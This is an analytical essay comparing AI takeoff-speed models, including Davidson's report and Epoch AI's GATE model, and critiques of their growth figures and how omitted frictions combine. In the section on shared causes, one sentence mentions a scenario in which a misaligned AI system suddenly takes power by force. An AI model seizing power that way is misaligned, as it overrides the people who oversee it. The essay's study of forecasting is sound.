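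Even there, a friction can shorten takeoff if it holds developers back beforehand. In Davidson's eight-year toy calculation, developers cover one of the four orders of magnitude by raising the largest training run's share of the world's chips tenfold. If a shortage of money or a pause on large training runs had left room to raise that share a hundredfold, the increase would cover two orders of magnitude, and the other two would take about five years.

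*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* treats the unused room for higher spending, better chips and better software as three fixed amounts. Takeoff starts at a set level of capability and ends when developers have used up all three.

### How fast the inputs are

Davidson's three-year median cannot be a ceiling on speed, because a ceiling requires inputs at the fast end and Davidson mostly used his best guesses. He assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for training human-level AI had been doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested a doubling time of one to two years. He calls this assumption conservative and says a faster rate would speed up takeoff.

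In about 1 percent of Davidson's simulations, takeoff finishes within 0.3 years, or roughly four months. Treating that as the minimum length of takeoff would be of little use for planning because it is so short.

It is harder to say whether GATE gives an upper bound. Potlogea and Ho consider its default prediction, that world output will grow by 23 percent in 2027, far too aggressive, but Greenblatt found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median takeoff. Both criticisms could be right, because the model could be too fast in the early years and too slow in the later ones. The early growth comes partly from the enormous investments that the planner makes from the start, while Greenblatt is mainly concerned with what AI could do once it surpasses people.

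GATE's equations also allow faster paths than the one it gives. The planner chooses investments to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, so it weighs living standards now against faster automation. A government in an arms race might accept lower living standards, invest more and reach full automation sooner.

### A ceiling on output

A narrower claim survives these objections. *Explosive growth from AI automation* criticises people who say physical limits or scarce resources will stop growth but don't calculate convincingly how much growth those limits would allow. Davidson's formula for partial automation does give a specific limit. If AI automates 20 percent of tasks and rho, the substitution parameter, is −0.5, output can at most double, even with unlimited AI. Slow adoption can only keep output below that level.

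This claim avoids the problem of uneven lags because it is about the level of output at one time, not the gap between milestones. It also states its value of rho, so people who prefer another value can work out their own ceiling. But it holds only if technology outside AI stays fixed and no new tasks appear.

Davidson also estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed the same. His summary gives sixfold, so these figures are rough.

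A model without lags may put an upper bound on the level of output but not on its growth rate. Suppose output doubles between the time weak AI takes effect and the time strong AI does. Without lags, this takes three years, which is growth of about 26 percent a year. If weak AI's effects are delayed by four years and strong AI's by two, the same doubling takes one year, which is growth of 100 percent. Output is never higher than it would have been without lags, but it grows much faster while it catches up.

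The ceiling on output also rises as AI automates more tasks, from twofold when 20 percent are automated to a thousandfold when 90 percent are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which tasks that are hard to improve limit growth. It contrasts them with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough. The ceiling at a given share of automated tasks therefore doesn't limit how fast that share can rise.

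## The case that the models are systematically too fast

Critics say that takeoff models' durations are too short and their growth rates too high. They also say that modellers keep the feedback loops that speed AI up and leave out the obstacles that slow it down. These two charges need different evidence. One bad input can make a model too fast even if it leaves out nothing important. A model whose omissions all favour speed may still be only slightly too fast, if the missing obstacles are small.

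### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it will meet the same obstacles as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people and institutions will decide how it changes society. A normal technology in their sense can still be as important as electricity or the internet.

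Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, split the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. The obstacles in the table come mostly from a guide that he and his co-author wrote in September 2025 for AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
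| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | People learning new habits and ways of working |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations and laws, which often need many parties to agree |

Takeoff models describe the first stage in most detail, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the last stage is the hardest to predict, because institutions may fail to change even when everyone can see the harm in not changing. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

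Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that use included dictation software. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Doctors risk malpractice suits if they rely too heavily on a chatbot, and regulators control which medical devices they can use.

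Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption slows innovation as well as delaying AI's effects. If it only delayed the effects, Davidson's estimate of capability takeoff could still be right. Self-driving cars, one of Narayanan's examples, improve through experience on real roads, and their makers can only put more cars on the road as fast as safety allows. On the reading in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. If AI needed five rounds to get from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks, and each round needed two years of outside use, takeoff would last ten years, however fast the research went.

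The main reply, from the same post, is that an AI that becomes extremely good at tasks it can practise in the laboratory, such as coding, might develop general skills that carry over to other work without much real-world feedback. An AI company can use AI to write software internally without first persuading hospitals or regulators. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions but little evidence about the technology they are adopting.

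Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the guide, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. A reader can therefore agree with them about hospitals and still think that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent in three years. Only the claim that progress has to wait for deployment contradicts that forecast.

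### Superintelligence and evidence against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. They argue that the important quality is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people gain through their tools. Because AI is one of those tools, they compare AI alone with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where a computer's speed is decisive and a human partner adds almost nothing.

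*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is close to true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. It also doubts that speed is AI's only advantage. Earlier methods of predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent, and the paper attributes the difference to a human limit unrelated to speed.

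Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design, matters more for takeoff models. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

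They have named other evidence that would count against their view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. According to a second-hand account from a commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026.

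The most direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be rapid, deep adoption of a new capability in a regulated field. Even this might not settle the matter, because they and their opponents disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. They measure how much people use it and for what, while their opponents often count how many people have tried it. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios only make sense to people who expect superintelligence. Their thesis therefore gives no takeoff duration to compare with Davidson's.

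### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) does give a number, and it is very small. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts from Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (output per unit of combined labour and capital) by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. He therefore needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average cost saving there.

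He gets the share by multiplying two estimates. About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of output, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. A study of computer vision suggests that automation would be profitable within ten years for about 23 percent of the exposed tasks. The product is 4.6 percent of the economy.

For the cost saving, he uses experiments in which AI tools cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is roughly 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

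Other economists have used different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his result. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's formula with newer evidence and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

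Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s, and the calculation holds them fixed for ten years. If AI keeps improving, it will affect more tasks and save more on each. The same formula gives a gain of 25 percent over the decade, or about 2.3 percent a year, if AI affects half the economy and saves 50 percent on those tasks. That is more than thirty times Acemoglu's result, but far below explosive growth of 30 percent a year.

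Even those inputs leave out the feedback loop in Davidson's model. Hulten's theorem converts a given set of cost savings into a productivity gain, but it cannot predict how the savings will grow. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum reply, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the channels most likely to matter. His number is a useful estimate of what early generative AI might do if firms adopted it where it was profitable, but it is weak evidence against a model of AI that can do all cognitive work.

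### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, who introduced the semi-endogenous growth model, and his colleague Christopher Tonetti make an argument that doesn't depend on AI staying as it is. They treat every task as essential to production, so the tasks an economy does worst hold back its total output, however much it produces on the others.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate from American economic history that machines have become more productive at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the list of automated tasks had stopped growing in 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. On this account, most of this growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

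They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output on the others stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of the economy's costs that went on the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−rho). Software is about 2 percent of the economy, and Jones and Tonetti guess that cognitive tasks are about a third. The table gives the formula's results for both and for the automation of 95 percent of the economy.

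| σ | Software (2 percent) | All cognitive tasks (one third) | 95 percent of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.67 (Davidson's best guess) | 1.04 times | 2.3 times | 400 times |

With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, infinite productivity on every cognitive task raises output by less than a fifth. That σ is equivalent to a rho of about −2.3, whereas Davidson's best guess for rho is −0.5, equivalent to a σ of 0.67. Jones and Tonetti's result therefore depends on a value in the range that *Explosive growth from AI automation* suggests economists might find implausible.

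The one-fifth figure is also low because the formula holds output on the other tasks fixed. If AI did half of all paid work, the people who used to do it would look for other work. If they doubled the labour on the tasks that people still do, and the machines elsewhere stayed the same, output would rise by nearly 50 percent with σ at 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti also build a full growth model in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, and new ideas speed up automation. They run it with two sets of inputs:

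- If machines start out improving at the pace they have in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people's incomes are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.
- If all machines start out improving at the pace they have in the computer industry, growth begins at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

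In the second case, the feedback loop is strong enough to cause an explosion. In a simpler equation with equally strong feedback, the explosion would come after about 23 years. In the full model it takes about 40, because the economy first has to automate its weak links.

These results come from the version of 29 March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti call preliminary, and the numbers have changed between versions. The February abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more instead of 3. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a version in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040. By July, the fastest scenario had growth rising to 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor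 expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does.

The evidence on past automation is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines did in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves little to extrapolate.

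Jones and Tonetti's model also leaves out adoption delays. Firms switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker, much as in Davidson's model. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow acceleration to weak links, and they assume that tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Davidson assumes. They also take the starting pace of automation from historical data. Their work therefore supports the charge that the growth rates in takeoff models are too high, but it doesn't show that frictions are the reason.

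AI could become dangerous quickly even if economic growth were slow. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the economy has to automate the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates, but that someone who wants to cause harm only has to break one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help an attacker hack the financial system long before it made the economy much larger.

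### Critiques of Davidson's own inputs

Two reviews criticise assumptions within Davidson's model. One of them, Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, gives five independent arguments for longer median timelines, one of which involves doubts about whether deep learning can reach full automation. The review also criticises the parallelisation penalty, the exponent λ that accounts for duplicated work in the research equation. Kannegieter presented the review to Davidson, who encouraged him to publish it.

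Ten times as many researchers make progress about five times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only about 1.3 times as fast if λ is 0.1. This matters a great deal once AI can do research, because the model's acceleration comes mainly from millions of copies of an AI researcher. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the model reaches full automation in 2040 if λ is 0.7 and five years later if λ is 0.1. The delay is smaller with his aggressive inputs, under which the model reaches full automation in 2027, and larger with his conservative ones.

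But Kannegieter's five years are a delay in full automation, which lengthens takeoff only if the 20 percent milestone is delayed by less. Some of the delay probably falls within takeoff, since that is when AI adds the most researchers, but we can't simply add the five years to Davidson's three. And 0.1 is an extreme value, at which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 7 percent.

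The other review, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns the model's structure. Davidson has to assume how task difficulty is distributed between the easiest and hardest tasks, which determines how many more tasks AI can do with each increase in effective compute. The critic altered the code for this distribution and found that small changes substantially shifted both the date of full automation and the speed of takeoff.

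Oddly, the distribution also implies that making it harder to automate 100 percent of tasks can bring the earlier milestones forward, though in reality making the hardest tasks harder would not obviously make the easier ones easier. According to the critic, some of Davidson's best-known results depend on unstated assumptions of this kind. These results include the claims that a slower takeoff means AI reaches human level sooner and that takeoff cannot last more than ten years unless human-level AI is extremely difficult to build.

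The critic says the model needs "bridging premises", statements connecting its variables to what happens in the world. Suppose the model says that AI can do 60 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 2020. To apply that to the economy, a forecaster has to say which new tasks people have taken up since 2020, and how quickly workers who lost the old tasks have moved to them. Without such premises, the model's precise results may support only vague claims about the economy. This is a reason to be less confident in the three-year median, but it doesn't show that the median is too short, because a different distribution could make takeoff either shorter or longer.

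### Do the omissions lean one way?

Davidson's simplifications err in both directions, so a critic who wants to show that the model is biased toward fast takeoff has to argue that the frictions it omits are larger or more certain than the omitted factors that would speed takeoff up.

Narayanan and Kapoor provide the best argument that the models are systematically too fast. Earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly for reasons that still apply, such as habits, liability and outdated institutions. The models also omit factors that could speed up takeoff, but most of these have no comparable record, since nobody has yet seen an AI that exceeds human ability in all cognitive work. If modellers leave out both kinds of factor because both are hard to put into equations, they omit well-documented delays along with speculative accelerations, and the model will probably be too fast.

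The models may already reflect part of this record, though, because modellers estimate some inputs from past data. Adoption lags are the largest documented friction that Davidson leaves out entirely, and they affect economic growth far more directly than they affect AI capabilities. The charge that the models are too fast is therefore strongest against his growth figures, which he himself thinks are too high.

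The critics also leave things out, and their omissions tend to make their forecasts too slow. Acemoglu leaves out improvements in AI and new science. Jones and Tonetti let the feedback loop speed machines up over time, but they base its starting pace on past automation, which AI could exceed. Anyone who calls Davidson biased for leaving out slow hospitals should also correct Acemoglu's 0.7 percent for AI that can do far more than the systems he had evidence about.

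## Do omitted factors multiply, add or cancel?

The total error in a takeoff model depends partly on how the omitted factors combine, but critics and defenders mostly argue about which factors are missing and how large they are. Suppose a model gives a takeoff of 3 years and leaves out three frictions, each of which makes whatever it acts on take 1.5 times as long. The corrected answer could be about 10 years or only 4.5, depending on where the frictions act.

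### Four arrangements of the same three delays

Frictions multiply when they all slow the same process. Suppose slow data collection cuts a laboratory's research speed by a third, a shortage of engineers cuts the remaining speed by a third, and security rules cut what is left by another third. The laboratory then works at about 30 percent of its original speed, so work that would have taken 3 years takes 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 10 years.

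Frictions add when each one slows a separate stage. The 3 years might consist of a year of research, then a year of building data centres, then a year of fitting the AI to its tasks. If a different friction makes each stage take 50% longer, the total becomes 4.5 years, and each friction adds half a year whether or not the others exist. The length of the stage matters as much as the size of the friction, since tripling a one-month stage adds only two months.

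Some processes run in parallel. If research, construction and retraining all start together, and each would take 3 years without friction and 4.5 with it, takeoff takes 4.5 years. Removing the friction from one or two of them would not shorten it.

The remaining arrangement is a whole that depends on its weakest part. Suppose research consists of three equally important kinds of work that are complements. If their speeds are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the overall speed is

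(s₁^rho/3 + s₂^rho/3 + s₃^rho/3)^(1/rho)

With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for rho, the substitution parameter, slowing one of the three kinds of work by a factor of 1.5 lengthens takeoff from 3 years to about 3.5. The same friction lengthens takeoff by a larger percentage if AI speeds up the other two kinds. Once those two are unlimited, it lengthens the remaining time by the full 50 percent. This is Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument applied to a delay.

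| Where the frictions act | Takeoff with one friction | Takeoff with all three |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same process | 4.5 years | 10.1 years |
| Each on its own third of the time | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Each on one of three parallel processes | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Each on one of three complementary kinds of work | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

Accelerants combine by the same rules as frictions. Two accelerants that each speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.3 reduce the 10 years to about 6. If the frictions act on separate stages and the accelerants act on all of them, 4.5 years become 2.7, which is less than the model's original 3. If the accelerants act on only two of three parallel processes, the total stays at 4.5 years because the third process still takes that long.

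Effective compute is a product of several quantities, so their growth rates add, and delays to them don't multiply. In Davidson's simple calculation, a friction that slows software progress by a factor of 1.5 lowers the total growth rate from 110 percent a year to about 97 percent, so crossing the millionfold gap takes about 14 years instead of 13.

But delays can multiply within one of those growth rates. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson writes that rising human investment and AI automation multiply each other's effect on research. If investment doubles the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the input is four times as large. The effects of a hiring freeze and a ban on AI assistants would therefore multiply too.

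Davidson adds 30 percent to his durations to account for three frictions, and the size this implies for each one depends on how they combine. If they multiply, each adds about 9 percent on average, but if they run in parallel, each could add as much as 30 percent. A critic who thinks 30 percent is too little might disagree with him about the size of the frictions or only about how they combine.

### Early and late delays in a feedback loop

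The examples so far assume that progress would be steady without friction. In takeoff models, AI speeds up its own development, so a friction's effect also depends on when it acts.

When Davidson's simplified takeoff is scaled to last 3 years, going from 20 to 60 percent of tasks takes 2.25 of those years, because progress speeds up as fewer tasks remain. A friction that multiplies time by 1.5 lengthens takeoff to 4.1 years if it acts only up to 60 percent, and to 3.4 years if it acts only after that.

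An early slowdown delays the AI that would have helped with everything afterwards, so every later milestone slips by the same 1.1 years. A late slowdown causes less delay because the process is almost finished.

Many frictions slow only AI's contribution to research. If laboratories distrust their AI systems, for example, the human researchers carry on as before. In the simplified takeoff, people working without AI would need 7.5 years. A friction that removes a third of the extra speed AI provides lengthens takeoff from 3 years to about 3.6, and three such frictions, each removing a third of what remains, lengthen it to 4.7. More frictions of this kind cannot lengthen it beyond 7.5 years. Multiplying the three factors would give 10 years, which is wrong here because it implies that AI makes research slower than it is without AI.

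A friction can also postpone takeoff without lengthening it. Davidson ties software efficiency to cumulative research spending, which he expects to grow by 25 percent a year. Suppose a friction has always wasted a third of that spending. Every level of software efficiency then arrives about 1.6 years later, including the levels needed for takeoff to start and end, so takeoff lasts just as long. This holds only while people do the research and spending keeps growing at the same rate. A friction that first appears during takeoff delays the end but not the start, so takeoff lasts longer.

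### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

A strong enough feedback loop reaches infinity on a finite date. A minimum delay in each cycle, however short, prevents this.

Suppose the level of technology, A, starts at 1 and grows according to

dA/dt = A(t)²/3

with time in years. The solution is A = 3/(3 − t), which becomes infinite after exactly 3 years. Now suppose that each advance needs a year of testing and installation before it can help with further research. Growth then depends on the technology of a year ago:

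dA/dt = A(t − 1)²/3

with A equal to 1 at all times before the start. This equation can be solved one year at a time. During the first year, the right-hand side contains only the old level of 1, so A grows steadily by a third, and A = 1 + t/3. Putting that result into the right-hand side gives the second year, A = 1 + (1 + (t − 1)/3)³/3. The second year's result gives the third, and so on.

| Year | A with no delay | A with a one-year delay |
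|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Infinite | 2.6 |
| 5 | | 7.8 |
| 7 | | 72 |
| 8 | | About 600 |

Growth in each year depends on values from the year before. If those are finite, A is also finite at the end of the year, and the same reasoning applies to every later year. A one-day delay would work the same way, in shorter steps.

The reviewer of Davidson's draft made the same point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* and rated it a medium-severity criticism. But the reviewer also thought it plausible that delays such as rearranging workflows would shrink towards zero as AI approaches human level.

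The result has little bearing on Davidson's 3-year median, because his model limits how efficient software can become, so its curves never reach infinity. A short delay also barely changes the finite part of the curve. A reaches 10 after 2.7 years without a delay and after about 3.0 years with a one-month delay. As the table shows, growth with a one-year delay is still explosive in the everyday sense. The delay limits how many cycles fit into a year, but each cycle can bring a larger gain than the one before.

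The delay from training runs matters more once AI does all the research. Davidson expects the first doubling of software efficiency after that to take a month or less. If every improvement has to wait for a training run lasting several months, progress can't go that fast unless each run brings several doublings. Davidson lists repeated training runs of this length as a possible bottleneck but still expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it within a year.

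The conclusion depends on the minimum delay, and the average delay can be long without preventing an explosion. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, study growth that responds to the whole past at once:

x′(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(t − s) f(x(s)) ds

Here f is the strength of the feedback, and the weight w is the influence of each past moment. In one example, f(x) is (1 + x) raised to a power above 1. If the most recent past has any positive weight, x becomes infinite in finite time whatever the other weights are, even if most of the influence comes from ten years ago.

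A theorem by Brunner and Yang, which Appleby and Patterson cite, also covers cases in which the weight shrinks to zero for the most recent moments. With the same f, there is still an explosion as long as the weight shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the delay.

In the economy, a few organisations that use each advance immediately might therefore keep the loop going, even if nearly everyone else takes years. An AI developer could be one of them, since it can use a new system internally the day the system is finished. A fixed delay rules out infinite growth only if every route around the loop includes one. Weaker feedback rules it out even without a fixed delay. If f grows only slightly faster than x, like x times its logarithm, growth keeps accelerating but x stays finite at every date.

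### Factors of unknown direction

All the frictions in the 10-year example change the length of takeoff in the same direction. But for some omissions, such as data, even Davidson does not know whether correcting the model would lengthen or shorten takeoff.

Suppose a model predicts a 3-year takeoff but omits three factors that all act on the same process. Each is equally likely to lengthen or shorten takeoff by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others. Takeoff then lasts 10.1 years with probability 1/8, 4.5 years with probability 3/8, 2 years with probability 3/8 and 0.9 years with probability 1/8. It is as likely to take more than 3 years as less, so 3 years is still the natural middle estimate.

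Some omitted factors offset one another, so the range widens, on a ratio scale, with the square root of the number of factors. The typical error is a ratio of 1.5 for one factor. For three factors it is 1.5 raised to the power √3, or about 2, which gives a range of roughly 1.5 to 6 years. Quadrupling the number of factors squares the typical error, so for twelve factors it is about 4, which gives a range of roughly 9 months to 12 years.

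The average rises with the number of factors, because a doubling adds more years than a halving removes. It goes from 3 years to 3.8 with three factors and to almost 8 with twelve, while the middle estimate stays at 3.

Davidson's personal probabilities follow this pattern, with about the same median as his model but a wider range. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, the extra width is about what nine independent factors would add if each could multiply or divide the result by 1.5. He made the adjustment by eye, so this comparison describes only its size.

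The middle estimate moves if the factors act on parallel processes. Suppose three independent processes each have an equal chance of taking 2 years or 4.5. If takeoff needs all three, it has a seven in eight chance of taking 4.5 years, because one slow process is enough to delay it. If any one of them is enough, as with three different ways of getting more training data, it has a seven in eight chance of taking 2 years. So the model's answer may not be in the middle even when we are unsure about the direction of every factor.

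### Shared causes

The square-root rule also requires the factors to be independent, but many frictions probably share causes. A government that is slow to approve power lines is likely to be slow to approve chip factories and medical software. A firm that struggles to retrain its staff will probably struggle to reorganise them.

In the coin-flip example, the two extreme results, 10.1 years and 0.9 years, have a combined probability of one in four. If a single cause decides the direction of all three factors, only these two results are possible. On a logarithmic scale, the range then widens in proportion to the number of factors instead of its square root. When processes run in parallel, a shared cause makes a shorter time more likely. The chance of 4.5 years falls from seven in eight to one in two, because the quick outcomes now happen together.

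Davidson allowed for correlations between the inputs to his simulations. The strongest is between investments in different parts of AI, since a surge of money into software research would probably come with one into hardware. He thinks he overestimated these correlations, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes. But he never let an input fall outside his conservative and aggressive values, which makes the extremes too mild. His separate 30 percent adjustment for frictions is a single figure, so it doesn't show how closely he thinks the frictions are linked.

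AI itself could also remove several frictions at once. A system that can draft permit applications, train staff and test software would weaken three delays in the same year. If the three frictions in the example all slow the simplified takeoff but disappear when AI can do 60 percent of tasks, takeoff lasts 8.3 years instead of 10.1. If they disappear at 40 percent, it lasts 6.1 years. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system suddenly takes power by force, which would end every friction on the same day.

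Independent arguments for a delay do not always produce independent delays. If each of the five arguments in Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* justified a factor of 1.5 on the same process, multiplying them would lengthen it more than sevenfold. But some of their effects overlap. If deep learning falls short and the field has to wait for a new method, duplicated research matters less, because the wait could determine the date however fast existing research moves.

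### Evidence that would tell the structures apart

Modellers can test for interactions by adding frictions one at a time and then together, as Epoch AI has done with its GATE model. If each friction alone makes takeoff 1.5 times as long and three together make it about 3.4 times as long, they act on the same process. If three together cause no more delay than one, they run in parallel.

Davidson's analysis of which inputs matter most cannot show how inputs interact, because he varied each one while holding the others fixed. The reviewer asked him to measure the joint effect of every pair of inputs, and to average over the possible values of the rest instead of fixing them at their defaults. Modelers could run the same test on delays once a model includes them.

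A model can only show the structure its author built into it, so evidence of how delays actually combine has to come from records of AI projects. The most useful records would show when each piece of work began and ended, from data collection to the use of the finished system. These dates would suggest whether the work ran in parallel or in sequential stages. Cases in which someone removed or shortened a single delay are even better evidence. If a laboratory halves its testing time and its releases come no faster, something else was limiting their speed.

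To assess the fixed-delay result, researchers would need to measure the shortest time between finishing an AI system and using it to build the next one. A falling average would not be enough, because the minimum could stay at three months. Comparing countries and industries would show whether frictions are correlated. If places that are slow to approve AI systems are also slow to build data centres and retrain workers, forecasters should treat those delays as largely one factor with a wide range.

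## What happened when Epoch added frictions to its GATE model

Epoch AI built some frictions into its GATE model, found the results too extreme, and added three more that users can switch on or off. Potlogea and Ho later published results with and without the added frictions, which cut growth substantially in the middle of the transition but did not prevent explosive growth at the end.

### Three modules

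In the first module, money buys effective compute. Epoch AI's documentation explains that the supply grows through installing more chips, designing better chips or writing better algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip immediately, whereas better designs improve only the chips made afterwards. Research has diminishing returns, and progress stops when technology reaches a physical limit. For chips, the default limit is 100,000 times today's computation per dollar.

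The second module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. That share starts at 10 percent and stays there until training passes a threshold. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100 percent at about 10^36.5 operations. With the default settings in Epoch AI's paper, the rise covers about six orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points.

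By that rule, going from 20 to 100 percent takes a little over five orders of magnitude, more than Davidson's best guess of four. So a narrow gap doesn't explain GATE's fast growth, although the model does let developers cover some of the gap by running systems for longer.

Compute also determines how many AI workers there are. The model divides the computation available for a task by the computation needed to match one person at it. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much computation as the easiest.

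The third module combines this labour with machines and buildings to produce output. A single planner then divides the output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, one year at a time. Users can also make output depend on a fixed input, such as land, but Epoch AI leaves this off by default.

### Frictions in the default version

The planner has to pay extra to expand quickly. For ordinary capital, adding an amount I to a stock K costs

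I + a·I²/(2K)

where a is one year by default. Chips have a steeper formula. If x is the amount added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the usual cost by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1)/(8x)

| Added in one year, as a share of the stock | Cost of ordinary capital | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.05 times the usual | 1.3 times |
| 50 percent | 1.25 times | 3.8 times |
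| 100 percent | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 200 percent | 2 times | 39 times |

Epoch AI bases the timescale in the chip formula on how long factories take to build. It assumes an exponent of 4 because the supply chain for AI chips is hard to expand.

The other main friction in the default version is the substitution parameter, rho, which Epoch AI sets at −0.65. The elasticities of substitution Epoch took from the literature range from 0.45 to 0.87, and −0.65 is roughly midway between the rho values they imply. Tasks are therefore slightly harder to substitute for one another than in Davidson's model, where rho is −0.5, but much easier than in Jones and Tonetti's, where it is about −2.3.

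The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticised the use of a single number for how well tasks substitute for each other in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. A single number implies that clipping a hedge and pouring a latte substitute for each other exactly as well as any other two tasks do. Benzell thinks most pairs of tasks are fairly good substitutes but a minority of close complements will hold the economy back, so he advises users to choose a value further below zero.

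### The default results

With the default settings, growth passes 20 percent a year when AI has automated only about 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho expected automation to speed up growth but were surprised by how early it did. Stronger bottlenecks between tasks usually did not prevent this.

The model's dates are harder to believe. It has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027 and puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. When Epoch AI announced the model, it gave a somewhat lower figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and called it unrealistic.

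The planner invests this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of that work under full automation. Reaching full automation even one year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. The planner also knows in advance that full automation is possible and what it will require.

Potlogea and Ho consider the prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" to turn out correct. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. If it grew at that rate for two years from the model's starting value of $110 trillion, 23 percent growth in 2027 would add about $27 trillion, compared with about $3.5 trillion at 3 percent growth.

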